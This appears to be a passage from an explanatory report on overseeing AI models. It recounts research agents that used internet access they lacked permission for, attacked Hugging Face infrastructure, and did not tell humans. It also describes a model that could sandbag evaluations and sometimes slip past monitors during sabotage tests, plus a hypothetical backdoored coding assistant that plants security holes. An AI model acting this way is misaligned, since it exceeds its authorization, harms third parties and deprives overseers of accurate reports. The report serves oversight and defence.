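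The transcripts also showed why the scoring program mattered so much. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that would prove they had completed a task. They thought this wouldn't be enough because the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The attack therefore stemmed largely from a false belief about the test, and nobody could have discovered that belief from a power meter or a traffic log.

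The reasoning also contained evidence of what the agents knew about the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some hesitated on ethical grounds but rarely stopped. Only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

Even this evidence has serious weaknesses. The AI readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and one failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the AI readers lying but couldn't rule it out, and they lacked the time to check the reasons in the table carefully. OpenAI had also blocked access to the internal research model, so they couldn't test how it would behave under different conditions.

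Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had led to the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions bear most directly on the model's aims, so even 1,300 transcripts left much about those aims unknown.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Investigators may learn less from models' written reasoning in the future. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes get past the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

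These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned overall and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, there could be fewer of them partly because Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

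OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine a model's alignment besides reading its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, went further in a post quoted by The Stack, writing that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now." Power and network readings can't replace it. Their advantage is that a model can leave a plan out of its reasoning but can't contact another computer without sending packets. If it left the plan out, staff would still see the contact but have less evidence of the reason for it.

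### Stopping unauthorized work without knowing the motive

Staff can stop a job that departs from its authorized work without first judging the intent of a person or model, and let others find out why it happened. A training server that contacts an unknown address has broken a rule whether the cause is an intruder, a misbehaving agent or a badly written update.

This approach would have been enough for several of the incidents in 2025 and 2026. ROME had no permission to mine cryptocurrency, and OpenAI's agents had none to use the internet, let alone attack Hugging Face. Nobody needed to know about the scoring program to see that these actions were unauthorized. An operator can therefore reasonably spend money on clear permissions and quick detection before trying to interpret intentions.

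However, the permissions have to be specific. A network administrator can't tell whether a port sweep is part of the job from "Run the hacking test", but can from "Attack only these 20 machines, and use the package server only to download software". Somebody also has to notice any violation and act on it. OpenAI already had a rule against internet access, but Fortune reports that the company didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

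A larger gap remains when a model with harmful aims does authorized work. Suppose the company in the earlier example, having trained a model on insecure code, now uses it as a programming assistant. An employee asks for a login page, and the model writes one with a hidden security hole. The job is scheduled, the account is approved, and the code goes to the company's usual code library. A monitor that compares the chip's current with recordings of declared work should not raise an alarm, because the recordings would come from the same model doing similar work. A check that the output came from the approved weights would also pass.

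The approval may rest on misleading evidence. If a model can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, as Astra could in OpenAI's experiments, its developers may approve it for work they would otherwise forbid. An employee could also replace the data in an approved training run without changing the run's size or schedule, and a company that wants to build something dangerous can authorize its own project.

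Developers can narrow this gap by testing models in many situations, reviewing the code the models write and limiting what even approved jobs may change. OpenAI says it now evaluates models like Astra for alignment before it allows internal use, and monitors everything they do, including their reasoning. Most of this requires access to the model and its inputs and outputs, which data-center staff usually don't have.
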